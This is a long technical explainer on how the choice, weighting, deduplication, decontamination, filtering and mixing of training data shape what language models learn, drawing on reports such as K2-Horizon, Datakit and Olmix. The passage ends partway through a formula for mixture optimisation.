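# How the selection, weighting and framing of training data shape what a language model learns

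## How a language model learns from a stream of documents

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Developers make one by running trillions of words of web pages, code, scientific papers and other writing through a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. After each portion of text, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make that text easier to predict. Most of the finished model's knowledge comes from this process, so it depends heavily on which documents developers choose, how much of each kind they use, what order they put them in, and what text they place around them.

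Developers rarely publish those decisions in full, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has released six models along with training data and code. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the team made the models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

### Tokens, loss and the gradient step

A language model processes text as tokens, which a separate program, the tokenizer, produces by cutting up the text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The choice of data already affects the tokenizer, before the model itself is trained. For its larger models, *K2-Horizon* derived a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens from a 25-gigabyte sample of text. It gave Arabic nearly a quarter of that sample so that the models would handle Arabic better than most multilingual models do.

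At each position in a document the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program looks up the token that really comes next and records a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With logarithms in base 2, the unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a token at one in ten costs 3.3 bits, and a token at nine in ten costs 0.15. For a whole document x the loss is

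ℓ(x; θ) = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and xₜ for the token at position t. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same quantity with the sign reversed, as a likelihood to maximise. The vertical bar means "given". Each prediction is about this token after this particular text, and nothing in the formula refers to truth or usefulness.

For each parameter, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The full list of these rates of change is the gradient. The program then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure with new text. Each of these gradient steps uses a large batch of documents. For the 375-billion-parameter model, a batch held 33.6 million tokens, and the first and longest stage of training took 450,000 steps. A thousand-token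 document therefore makes up about one part in 33,600 of the text used in a single step, and it contributes directly to no other step unless it is repeated.

Loss per token is a poor basis for comparing models with different tokenizers, because longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. Researchers therefore often use bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. A model that averages 2.4 bits of loss per token, on tokens that average four bytes, scores 0.6, and lower is better. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this correction is incomplete, using untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing and should all score the same, but on English web text the ones with vocabularies of about 24,000 tokens score best. Among 85 trained models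 with different tokenizers, bits per byte was also a poor predictor of task scores. The strongest of four correlations was −0.30, on a test of school mathematics.

Most of this problem disappears when both models use the same tokenizer, as they should in a controlled experiment on data, because any given text then has the same number of tokens per byte for both. Even then, a lower loss means only that a model predicts some text better. Whether it also gives better answers on a task has to be measured separately.

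### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest *K2-Horizon* model. It produces a base model, which continues documents fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

Midtraining continues with the same loss on a more selective mixture. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later adaptation to a target task, typically with more code, mathematics and instruction-style text mixed into general data. The K2 Team midtrained its model on about 1.9 trillion tokens, with an emphasis on long documents, reasoning and coding. The team also increased the amount of text the model can process at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

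In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with desired responses. The loss is still next-token loss, though developers usually count it only on the response, so the model reads the prompt without learning to produce it. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage elicits and formats abilities more than it adds them. That is a reasonable description of a small fine-tuning run, but it is harder to believe of a run as large as the K2 Team's, which used 330 billion tokens.

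In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers, a person's preferences or an automatic test supplies a score, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored well. No fixed document serves as the target. The K2 Team trained five specialised versions of its largest model this way, merged them into one, and then used supervised fine-tuning to repair weaknesses that had shown up in the merged model, although many accounts put reinforcement learning last. The team had also included conversations in assistant format in midtraining. The names of the stages are conventions, and a document's effect depends more on whether the training program applies next-token loss to it than on the name of the stage.

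### What a weight does

A training corpus has many sources, and the training program does not simply read them through from end to end. The team sorts documents into domains, groups that share a source, topic or quality level, and sets the probability pᵢ with which the program draws its next document from domain i. The probabilities add up to one. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the subject, write the resulting objective as an average over the mixture, which comes to

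L(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ · E[ℓ(x; θ) for x drawn from domain i]

Training lowers the average expected loss across domains, weighted by each domain's share of the mixture. The K2 Team based its pretraining on a mixture in which 36.8 percent of the tokens were web text, 13.4 percent source code, 12.7 percent mathematical reasoning and 5 percent text in languages other than English. The rest was various kinds of synthetic and instruction-style text.

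The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the average step is also a weighted sum, with pᵢ multiplying the gradient from domain i. Raising the multilingual share from 5 to 10 percent would double the multilingual term in the average step, but it would also take five percentage points from the other domains, since the shares must add up to one. But when two domains push a parameter in the same direction, text from either one helps both.

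Sampling a domain more often shows the model more of that domain's text and also makes errors on that text count for more in each update. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, separated these effects by keeping the documents the same and multiplying the loss on one domain. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge text for each token of mathematics. Doubling the loss on the mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 27.67 to 38.59 percent. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, rose from 31.40 to 32.27 percent.

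The first gain is large. The second is small, on a test where guessing earns about 25 percent, and the researchers chose the factor of two from several after seeing the scores. Larger factors went on raising the mathematics score and eventually cost knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that the number of tokens from a domain does not settle how much a model gets out of them. On average, at a given set of parameters, counting a domain's loss twice and sampling it twice as often add the same pull; the difference is that extra sampling brings in new text and a less noisy estimate of the gradient. (The equivalence is exact only for the plainest form of gradient descent. The optimisers in common use rescale the gradient before they apply it.)

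### Nine documents that say A and one that says B

Suppose that ten documents answer the same question. Nine give the answer A, one gives the answer B, and the text before the answer is identical in all ten. Let q be the probability that the model gives to B. Its average loss on the answer is

−0.9 log(1 − q) − 0.1 log q

and this is lowest where 0.9/(1 − q) = 0.1/q, that is, at q = 0.10. An ideal learner outputs B one time in ten. More confidence in A would not help: at q = 0.01 the average loss is 0.68 bits, against 0.47 at the optimum, because the single B document becomes so expensive. The general result, which Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, set out, is that next-token loss equals a measure of the gap between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data, plus a constant that no amount of training can change.

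If the team doubles the weight of the B document, it counts as two documents out of eleven, and the ideal learner gives B a probability of 2/11, about 0.18. The result here is the same whether the team samples the document twice as often or multiplies its loss by two. The team would need to weight it ninefold to make B as probable as A.

Labeling the documents makes the model's answer depend on text that a user can supply. Suppose the nine documents that answer A begin with "Source 1" and the tenth, which answers B, begins with "Source 2". The contexts now differ, so the model can reduce its loss on the answer to zero by learning to predict A with certainty after "Source 1" and B with certainty after "Source 2". If it also learns to predict the labels, it writes "Source 2" one time in ten, and its overall chance of producing B is still 0.10.

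Doubling the weight of the B document in this labelled corpus makes "Source 2" more frequent but does not change the answer after each label. If a user asks the question without a label, the objective does not determine the reply, because no training document had that form. A team that wants the objective to determine that reply has to leave some documents unlabelled. An instruction, a web address or a difference in writing style can have the same effect as a label, provided that it comes before the answer and distinguishes the documents.

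### Where real models depart from the example

Experiments support the basic tendency. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on requests for one random number from a named distribution, with answers sampled from that distribution. A single example doesn't show how often each number should appear, but the models learned these rates from many examples. Their error typically fell by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

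The example assumes, however, that the model has enough capacity to learn everything and trains until it can improve no further. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports results for four models fine-tuned on pairs of conflicting answers. GPT-2 XL, an older model from OpenAI, gave the two answers mean probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the newer Qwen3 gave them 0.37 each. Similar probabilities are expected for answers of equal weight, but an ideal learner would give them 0.50 each. Across the four models, between 15 and 31 percent of the probability went to other tokens. Even when there was only one answer to learn, the models gave it a probability between 0.60 and 0.66.

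A model's size also affects what it learns. In Krestnikov (2026), *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, models learned arithmetic from an error-free corpus and were tested by comparing the right answer with a fixed family of wrong ones. A model with 86 million parameters put 99.7 percent of the probability on the right answer, while one with 3.5 million parameters put 64.1 percent on it.

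The most serious omission is probably that what a model learns from one document depends on the others. Krestnikov also trained models on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule and were as common as the right ones, the 86-million-parameter model split its probability almost evenly between them. When 60 percent of the solutions were false, it preferred the false answer on 72 percent of the problems, and when 80 percent were false, it did so on 90 percent. Random mistakes had less influence. With one, two or four of them for each correct solution, the right answer received 56, 45 and 36 percent of the probability, compared with the 50, 33 and 20 percent expected from frequency alone.

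A plausible explanation is that correct solutions reinforce each other because the same few methods produce all of them, while scattered errors share no pattern to learn. However, Krestnikov tried to identify the mechanism and did not succeed, and smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on the main corpus. For the ten documents, these results suggest that 0.10 is a starting point, since an isolated error may end up below it but an answer that fits a pattern elsewhere in the corpus will not necessarily do so.

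Reinforcement learning rewards whichever answer scores best, regardless of how often each answer appears in the data. A finished assistant may therefore answer A every time, even if its base model gave B the share that the data implied. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that are 70 percent confident are right 70 percent of the time. Base models came close when they answered directly, but models that had been through reinforcement learning did not. Xie and colleagues partly reversed this effect in a small Qwen3 model, using supervised fine-tuning to cut its average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034.

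### The choices in the order a team makes them

Teams first choose which documents to keep, and this determines what each domain contains. They then set how often to sample each domain, pᵢ in the objective, by rule of thumb or with the help of small trial models.

Those shares and the amount of text available determine how many times the model sees each document. If a run covers N tokens and a domain has share pᵢ and contains Sᵢ tokens, the model sees each of the domain's documents pᵢN/Sᵢ times on average. Five percent of a 15-trillion-token run is 750 billion tokens, so a domain of 100 billion tokens would be repeated seven and a half times. Large pretraining runs typically process each document only once, according to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026). A stricter filter that halves the domain doubles the repetition count, unless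 the domain's share is also lowered.

The team next decides the order of the data, since the shares in the mixture can change during training. The largest *K2-Horizon* model switched mixtures after 7 trillion tokens because the run had started before all the data was ready. The team then chooses the format, meaning how to join documents into sequences of the length the model accepts and which tokens count towards the loss. Finally, it chooses the text to place in front of a document, such as a source label, a quality grade or an instruction. The team can still change this text after settling every data weight, because it affects only the context to the right of the bar in P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

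## Cleaning, filtering and sorting the documents

Raw web text makes poor training data. Pages include menus and cookie notices, the same press release appears on many sites, and some pages contain answers to the tests developers use to evaluate models. Marin, a project at Open Athena that trains language models in public, has documented how it handles these problems. In August 2026 it began its largest training run, a model with 535 billion parameters, which it plans to train on 18 trillion tokens of text (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

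*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, the pipeline Marin uses to prepare its data. For the latest large run, Datakit started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the tokens come from a few organisations, including NVIDIA and Hugging Face, whose datasets draw on public archives such as Common Crawl, a free copy of much of the web. Removing duplicates cut 2.13 trillion tokens, and removing benchmark answers cut another 13.66 billion. Datakit sorted the remaining 23.1 trillion or so into 200 buckets by topic and quality.

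Marin does not republish this collection. Anyone who wants it runs the same code and downloads each dataset from its maker, so code that a programmer withdraws from one of the sources also drops out of Datakit. The drawback is that nobody can rebuild the corpus exactly.

### Getting the text out of a web page

Web pages are written in HTML, which mixes text with layout code, and a program called an extractor picks out the parts worth keeping. The three extractors behind the largest open web datasets follow different rules. The oldest, jusText, splits a page into blocks and rates each one by its length, links and share of common words, which favours full sentences. Trafilatura is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well, while resiliparse applies a few fast rules to the layout tags.

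In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three extractors on the same pages, applied the same filters afterwards, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the results. In a separate experiment, they trained models on a mixture in which pages with data tables made up a fifth of the data, then tested them on questions about tables.

| Extractor | Tokens left after filtering | Average on general language tests | Score on table questions |
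|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 193 billion | 42.6 | 11.9 |
| trafilatura | 135 billion | 41.9 | 3.7 |
| jusText | 124 billion | 41.2 | 1.6 |

The three are hard to tell apart on the general tests, since scores also moved by about a point when the researchers repeated a run with smaller models. Their scores on tables differ widely. A model trained without the extra table pages scored 1.1, so models learned almost nothing from those pages once they had passed through jusText, which generally deletes tables. Using jusText also lowered scores on a code-writing test by up to 3.6 points. A team that checks only the general average will miss the mistake until someone uses the finished model for a task such as reading a spreadsheet.

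The choice of extractor also changes which pages get through the later filters. Of all the pages that survived, 61 percent did so with only one of the three extractors. Keeping every page that survived with any extractor, with a slightly looser filter for two of the three, raised the number of tokens by up to 71 percent, or 58 percent after another round of deduplication. Scores on the general tests did not fall.

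Datakit's main web datasets come from organisations that had already picked an extractor, so any text the extractor lost is also missing from Marin's data. Teams that start from raw pages can avoid some of these losses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a custom parser, written because the usual ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and code.

### Deduplication

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a hash for each document, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others, and keeps one document per hash. This alone removes a great deal from a raw crawl. The Beam team parsed 245 billion pages and had 97 billion documents left. Datakit's deduplication removed only 2.33 billion of 18.71 billion documents, or 12 percent, presumably because each of its sources had already been cleaned separately. These were shorter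 than average, so they held just 8 percent of the tokens.

The duplication that remains in such a collection is between datasets. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models for phones and similar devices, gives a similar figure of 11.6 percent for the share of tokens removed by deduplication across sources. Most of that overlap was between datasets that all came from Common Crawl.

A hash is useless against a copy with a new date at the top. For near-duplicates, teams compare the short sequences of tokens that two documents contain. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a collection of source code from 224 million repositories on the site GitHub, uses sequences of five tokens. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two files, their similarity is

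J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of sequences that both files contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. Nobody can compute this for every pair among billions of files. A method known as MinHash instead gives every possible sequence a random number and records the lowest number in each file. Any sequence in the two files is equally likely to have the lowest number overall, so the two recorded numbers match with probability J. Hugging Face repeats this with 256 different random assignments, and the share of matches estimates J to within about 0.03 for files near the threshold. An index then proposes likely pairs, and files with a similarity of at least 0.7 go into the same cluster.

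With that threshold, a copy can count as a new file even if only 4 percent of its tokens differ. Changing one token alters the five sequences that contain it, so in a thousand-token file with no repeated sequences, 20 scattered edits lower J to 0.82 and 40 lower it to 0.67.

Duplicates left in the corpus give documents unintended extra weight, since nine copies of a document count as much as one copy with nine times the weight. They also make a model more likely to memorise text word for word. Excessive deduplication also does harm, but it is harder to notice because the lost files leave no trace in the corpus. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article on the new release, reports that Hugging Face's team found a bug while building it that had made the previous version discard more files than intended. The new pipeline checks the similarity of each proposed pair before grouping them.

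Even when the grouping code works, it can cause dissimilar files to be discarded. If file A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster, though A and C may have little in common. The training set keeps only one of them, from the repository with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Hugging Face also publishes the full collection with every near-duplicate and its cluster number, so other teams can choose for themselves which files to keep.

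### Removing benchmark answers

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Many of these questions are online with their answers, and a model that has trained on them can score well from memory. Developers can easily overlook test questions in open datasets because, as Held warns, a portion labeled "train" may contain another benchmark's test questions.

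Datakit removes an entire document if it shares any 13 consecutive words with a benchmark item. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.06 percent of what remained after deduplication. *MobileLLM-R2* applied a similar 13-gram rule to a different pool of text, using its own list of benchmarks, and removed 0.4 percent.

Exact matching wrongly discards an entire history book if it quotes the same line of a treaty as an exam question, and it misses exam questions that have been translated or reworded. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small mathematics model, therefore adds a filter that compares meaning, with a threshold tuned for each family of sources.

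Contamination also distorts the choice of data. If a team ranks candidate mixtures by benchmark score, as the MobileLLM-R2 team does, a source that leaks the answers will look better than it is. According to Common Crawl, Godey and colleagues' *Gaperon* (2026) showed that neural quality filters amplify contamination. A plausible reason is that many of these filters give high scores to text that resembles the clear questions and tidy answers in benchmarks.

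Researchers can look indirectly for leaks that word matching has missed by checking how loss falls as models and training runs grow. On clean data it follows a smooth curve, but leaked or duplicated text bends the curve because a large model can exploit such text better than a small one. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a study of data for Armenian language models, fitted the curve to models of up to one billion parameters and predicted a loss of 0.4675 bits per byte for a model with 1.3 billion. The measured loss was 0.4697, which is reassuring, although this method would miss a leak that helped models of every size equally.

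### Scoring quality

The oldest quality filters are simple rules. MobileLLM-R2's developers keep documents of 50 to 100,000 words that a language identifier rates as English with a score of at least 0.65. The training version of The Stack v3 leaves out files with any line of more than 1,000 characters. Such rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but a rule that suits one kind of text can discard good text of another kind. For *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred model, the developers switched off the rules about bullets, ellipses and short tables when they cleaned exam papers, which are full of all three. The remaining rules still removed 38.7 percent of the exam documents.

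Most recent pipelines add a classifier, a small model that gives each document a score. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains how the makers of DCLM, an influential web dataset from 2024, trained theirs. Their positive examples were synthetic instructions with answers from a set called OpenHermes 2.5, and top-rated replies from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Their negative examples were random web pages. They trained fastText, a fast program that represents a document by averaging numerical codes for its words, to tell the two groups apart. They then scored the whole corpus and kept the highest-scoring documents, about 11 percent in the version that Li and colleagues rebuilt.

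With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + N(x))

where P(x) is the probability of such a document among the positives and N(x) its probability among the negatives. So the score ranks text by how much more typical it is of the positive examples than of the web at large. Accuracy comes into it only so far as accurate text happens to be written in that style. DCLM's classifier favours instructions and question-and-answer text over encyclopedic prose, and a chatty but wrong explanation may well beat a correct court judgment. Writers can lose out for the same reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that automated filters can suppress legitimate text in dialects such as African American English. A model trained on the result will simply be worse at that dialect, and an average over standard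 tests is unlikely to reveal why.

Some teams start from explicit grades instead. The Beam developers had a language model score thousands of random documents per domain from 0 to 4, following a handwritten prompt for each domain. The Limite 1B team went further with its mathematics sources. It drew random samples from each source, asked a language model for a verdict with reasons, had each sampled problem solved afresh, and used the error rates to decide whether to include the source. This catches well-written but false answers, which a fastText classifier cannot do. The method is feasible because the team checks only a sample of each source, but the sources it accepts keep their remaining errors.

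### Sorting into buckets

Datakit sorts documents into five bands by its quality score. The thresholds differ by type of content, so code is compared with other code and mathematics with other mathematics. If all content shared the same thresholds, a classifier that gives high scores to fluent explanation would put most source code in the bottom band, and a model trained without that band would program badly.

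To sort documents by topic, Datakit uses an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then assigns each document to one of 40 topics, which are derived from the data rather than written in advance. Combining the 40 topics with the five bands gives 200 buckets, which average about 116 billion tokens each. The team used more than 1,000 small trial runs to help choose a sampling rate for each bucket.

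A sorting mistake does less harm than a wrong deletion, because the document is still there. But the sampling rate applies to a whole bucket. If a topic bucket combines two subjects and the model would benefit from more of only one, the team cannot raise the rate for that subject alone, and the trial runs will show a mediocre average for the pair.

### Rewriting weak documents

When a page contains useful facts but is badly written or surrounded by template text, developers can have a language model rewrite it instead of discarding it. For *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a model that handles text and images, developers reworded web pages that quality filters had rejected, kept the content, and obtained 500 billion tokens of clean text. Developers also rewrite good pages to get more text from them. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* describes an earlier web dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9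 trillion are synthetic, and most of those came from high-quality documents.

Rewriting can also introduce faults. A language model sometimes refuses a request, and if nobody checks, the refusal goes into the corpus as if it were a web page. The Jais 3 team added rules to catch these refusals, along with dumps of raw data and stray changes of script, and its filter removed 12.6 percent of the rewritten documents. Invented facts are harder to catch, because the rewriting model is best at producing the fluent style that gets a document past a quality classifier. DatologyAI, which sells data curation and reports good results from rewriting, says there is "no silver bullet" and that success depends on getting many choices right together.

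### Curation from a written specification

If language models can grade samples and rewrite pages, they might do the whole job. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, gives a language model the raw HTML of a page and a specification, in ordinary English, of what useful training data looks like. The model either turns the page into training text or discards it. This replaces both the extractor and the quality filter. (An earlier system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which HyperAI summarises, used a model of 0.6 billion parameters for extraction only.)

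From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, the method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's procedure and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Liang trained models of 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on this text, and they achieved up to 12.9 percent fewer bits per byte than models trained on either rival dataset. Loosening an ordinary filter adds text but lowers its average quality, so getting both more text and lower loss suggests that the older pipelines had been discarding many good pages.

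A specification is also easier to criticize and change than a classifier. Someone who thinks it is unfair to forum posts or dialects can read the relevant sentence and change it, whereas changing how a classifier scores documents means finding new examples and retraining it. The language model still has to interpret the specification, and its interpretation may have biases that the specification does not mention.

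Running a large model over billions of web pages is too expensive for most teams. Liang therefore used its decisions to train a cascade of three much cheaper programs: fastText, a neural network of 26 million parameters and another of 68 million. The cascade makes the same decision to keep or discard a page as the large model 94.6 percent of the time, so their decisions differ on 54 million of every billion pages. Even so, the cascade's data worked better than the large model's, lowering the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1 percent for the two larger models. This is most likely because the cascade is cheap enough to run on more pages and so supplies more fresh text. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, which is nearly enough for Marin's entire run.

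### How much better data has been worth

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the value of better data and better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public corpus. The 2019 pair was GPT-2 and OpenWebText, a corpus of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. They trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora from different years and scored them on ten benchmarks, because loss would not have been a fair measure across different corpora.

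With a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in computation, and the improvement in model recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were largely independent, since adding an effect for the data to an effect for the recipe accounted for 88 percent of the variance in scores.

The experiment is small. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough for a model of roughly 290 million parameters and 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 corpus is larger than that, so the comparison probably provides little evidence about the benefit of having more text. Patel and Han point out that it also undervalues work on models, because much of that work made very large runs possible. The benchmarks are fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, and some of the gain may come from filters that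 favour text resembling test questions. All the recipes and corpora are public, so the result does not cover what the leading companies do in private.

### The case against strict filtering

Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to large models. Every useless document takes up some of a small model's limited capacity, but they suggest that a large model may be able to absorb a lot of junk and still learn the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. If Marin kept only the best tenth of its 23.1 trillion tokens, an 18-trillion-token run would have to go through them nearly eight times, and Patel and Han argue that heavy repetition does more harm than lower average quality.

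NVIDIA's results support them. Models trained on its full Nemotron-CC dataset matched models trained on DCLM on the MMLU exam, and the dataset contains four times as much distinct real text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, partly from this dataset, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size by 5 points on MMLU.

The evidence on lost variety is more mixed. In the Armenian study, a model trained on a curated corpus needed about 10 percent fewer bits per byte on news than models trained on any of the web crawls, but the crawl-trained models did better on general web text and Wikipedia. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of data complement each other. That may be right, but the crawls still contained some of the web and Wikipedia text used in the tests, which must have improved those models' scores.

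The main reply is that strict filters work when a training run is short enough that the filtered text doesn't run out, so how strict to be depends on the length of the run. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, models trained on 276 billion tokens and did not need to repeat any. The strict filter left 386 billion tokens to draw from and gave an MMLU score of 52.9. Loosening it until 650 billion remained lowered the score to 47.4, although the average on general language tests hardly moved. Keeping the strict filter but using all three extractors to find more good pages supplied 565 billion tokens and gave a score of 51.4, about the same as the 51.7 from a milder loosening that left 540 billion. NVIDIA also got its best result in a shorter run, of one trillion tokens, from a high-quality subset, which beat DCLM by 5.6 points.

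The argument from spare capacity is weaker, and Patel and Han did not test it. In Krestnikov's experiments, the largest model resisted random errors but not a consistent false rule. Menus and garbled text may well do little harm to a large model, but it could still learn a widespread misconception.

A team can avoid much of this dispute if it doesn't have to either keep or delete every weak document. Datakit keeps low-quality text in separate buckets, which the team can sample rarely. Held defends keeping some of this text because a model will be given plenty of messy writing in use. Liang's results suggest that judging individual pages better can improve both quality and quantity. The largest model in Liang's comparison had 2.9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether that advantage holds at the scale of Marin's model.

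## Setting how often each source is sampled

Once a team has sorted its documents into domains, it has to choose p, the list of each domain's share of the mixture. The set of all possible lists is a simplex. With two domains it is a line segment, because one share determines the other, and with three it is a triangle.

A good list makes the finished model do well on chosen tasks. Suppose a model of fixed size trains on R tokens drawn with shares p, and let Lᵢ(p) be its loss on task i afterwards, in bits per byte of the correct answer. With n tasks, the problem is to find

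p* = arg min (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ(p)

where "arg min" means the p at which the average is lowest. Checking a single p means training a model to the end. With seven domains and shares in steps of ten percentage points there are already 8,008 mixtures to check, so nobody tries them all. Teams either follow a simple rule or experiment on small models and assume that the results carry over.

### Rules that need no experiments

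The simplest rule is to sample each domain in proportion to its size, which preserves the corpus's natural shares. Another is to give every domain the same share, which researchers call uniform or stratified sampling. Suppose a corpus is 95 percent web text and 5 percent code, and has as many tokens as the training run will use. With natural shares, the model trains on every document once, whereas with equal shares it trains on the code ten times and never uses 47 percent of the web text.

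Tempered sampling lies between the two. If qᵢ is the natural share of domain i, the new share is

pᵢ = qᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature T of 1 keeps the natural shares, and a very high temperature makes them nearly equal. Developers of multilingual models often use this rule to give more weight to languages with little text. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists a temperature of 1.43 for mBERT and 3.33 for mT5. In the invented corpus, those temperatures would raise code's share to 11 and 29 percent, respectively. The survey also describes UniMax, which makes the shares as equal as it can without repeating any domain more than a fixed number of times. With a limit of four, code's share would be 20 percent.

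These rules require no extra computation, but they depend only on the sizes of the domains. Code, for example, gets the same share even if it is badly written or none of the tasks involves programming.

### DoReMi: more weight where the model lags

DoReMi, from 2023, was an influential early attempt to set the shares automatically. A team first trains a small reference model with equal shares. It then trains a second small model and tracks the excess loss of each domain, which is how far the second model's loss lies above the reference model's. After each step, the share of domain j changes by the rule

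new pⱼ = pⱼ · exp(η · max(excessⱼ, 0)) / Z

where η sets the size of the change and Z makes the shares add up to one again. The team averages the shares over the whole run and trains the large model with the result.

In mathematical terms this is a minimax problem:

min over θ, max over p, of Σᵢ pᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(reference)]

Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the weighted excess loss and adjusts the shares to raise it, which pushes the model to improve on the sources where it is furthest behind the reference. The comparison with the reference is needed because some text is hard to predict however long a model trains on it. For example, a list of telephone numbers has a high loss, but training on more telephone numbers would not lower it much.

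DoReMi's loss estimates are noisy because each comes from fresh text. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* shows that the shares fluctuate widely during training, so their average takes a long time to settle. The paper's method smooths these changes by treating the shares as uncertain quantities, and it matched the average accuracy of a leading rival with 0.8 percent of the compute. A deeper limitation of DoReMi is that a domain's excess loss affects only that domain's share. If textbooks would help the model with exam papers, DoReMi can't account for it. Its formula also doesn't include the team's tasks.

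### Olmix: predicting a large run from many small ones

In most later methods, a team trains small proxy models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts their scores from the mixture, and then looks for the mixture with the best predicted score. RegMix, an early example, used 512 proxies for 17 domains and predicted scores with decision trees. *Data Mixing Laws*, from about the same time, used 20 proxies for 7 domains and an exponential formula. Other methods used 4 or more proxies, and few of their developers explained how they chose the number.

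Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested such choices one at a time in *Olmix* while preparing the data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For most tests, they split a large web dataset into 24 topics and checked the chosen mixtures by training models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They settled on the following procedure.

First, the team draws random mixtures centred on the natural shares. Letting some mixtures omit domains worked best when the domains were web topics, but including every domain in every mixture worked better when they were hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. This is probably because some web topics are not worth including, and a proxy trained without a topic provides the clearest evidence of that.

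The team then trains one proxy per mixture and measures its loss on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. A proxy is useful if it ranks mixtures in the same order as a larger model would. Proxies with 15 million parameters or more had a rank correlation of about 0.89 with the one-billion-parameter models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For proxies with one million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73. This seems to contradict RegMix, which reported good results with one-million-parameter proxies, but Chen and colleagues found from RegMix's public code that its "1M" model had closer to 15 million parameters. They chose 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens for their own proxies.

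In the third step, the team fits a separate formula for each task:

fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ·p)

Here cᵢ is a loss that no mixture can get below, and Aᵢ is a list with one number per domain. The dot means multiplying each number by that domain's share and adding up the products. A strongly negative number means that the domain greatly lowers the loss on the task. Because of the exponential, each further percentage point of a helpful domain lowers the loss by less than the one before.

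With m domains, the formula has m + 1 unknown numbers, so determining them takes at least m + 1 proxies. In tests with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains, about 3(m + 1) proxies were enough to bring the error close to zero. That is 75 proxies for 24 domains and would be 603 for Marin's 200 buckets, for which the project ran more than 1,000. The number of proxies also explains why earlier papers recommended different formulas: one rival formula fitted best with 25 proxies, while the exponential formula fitted best with 75 or more. Fitting a separate formula to each task gave a slightly lower average loss, 0.765 bits per byte, than fitting a single formula to the average of all tasks, which gave 0.774.

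Finally, a solver finds the mixture that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(p) + λ Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

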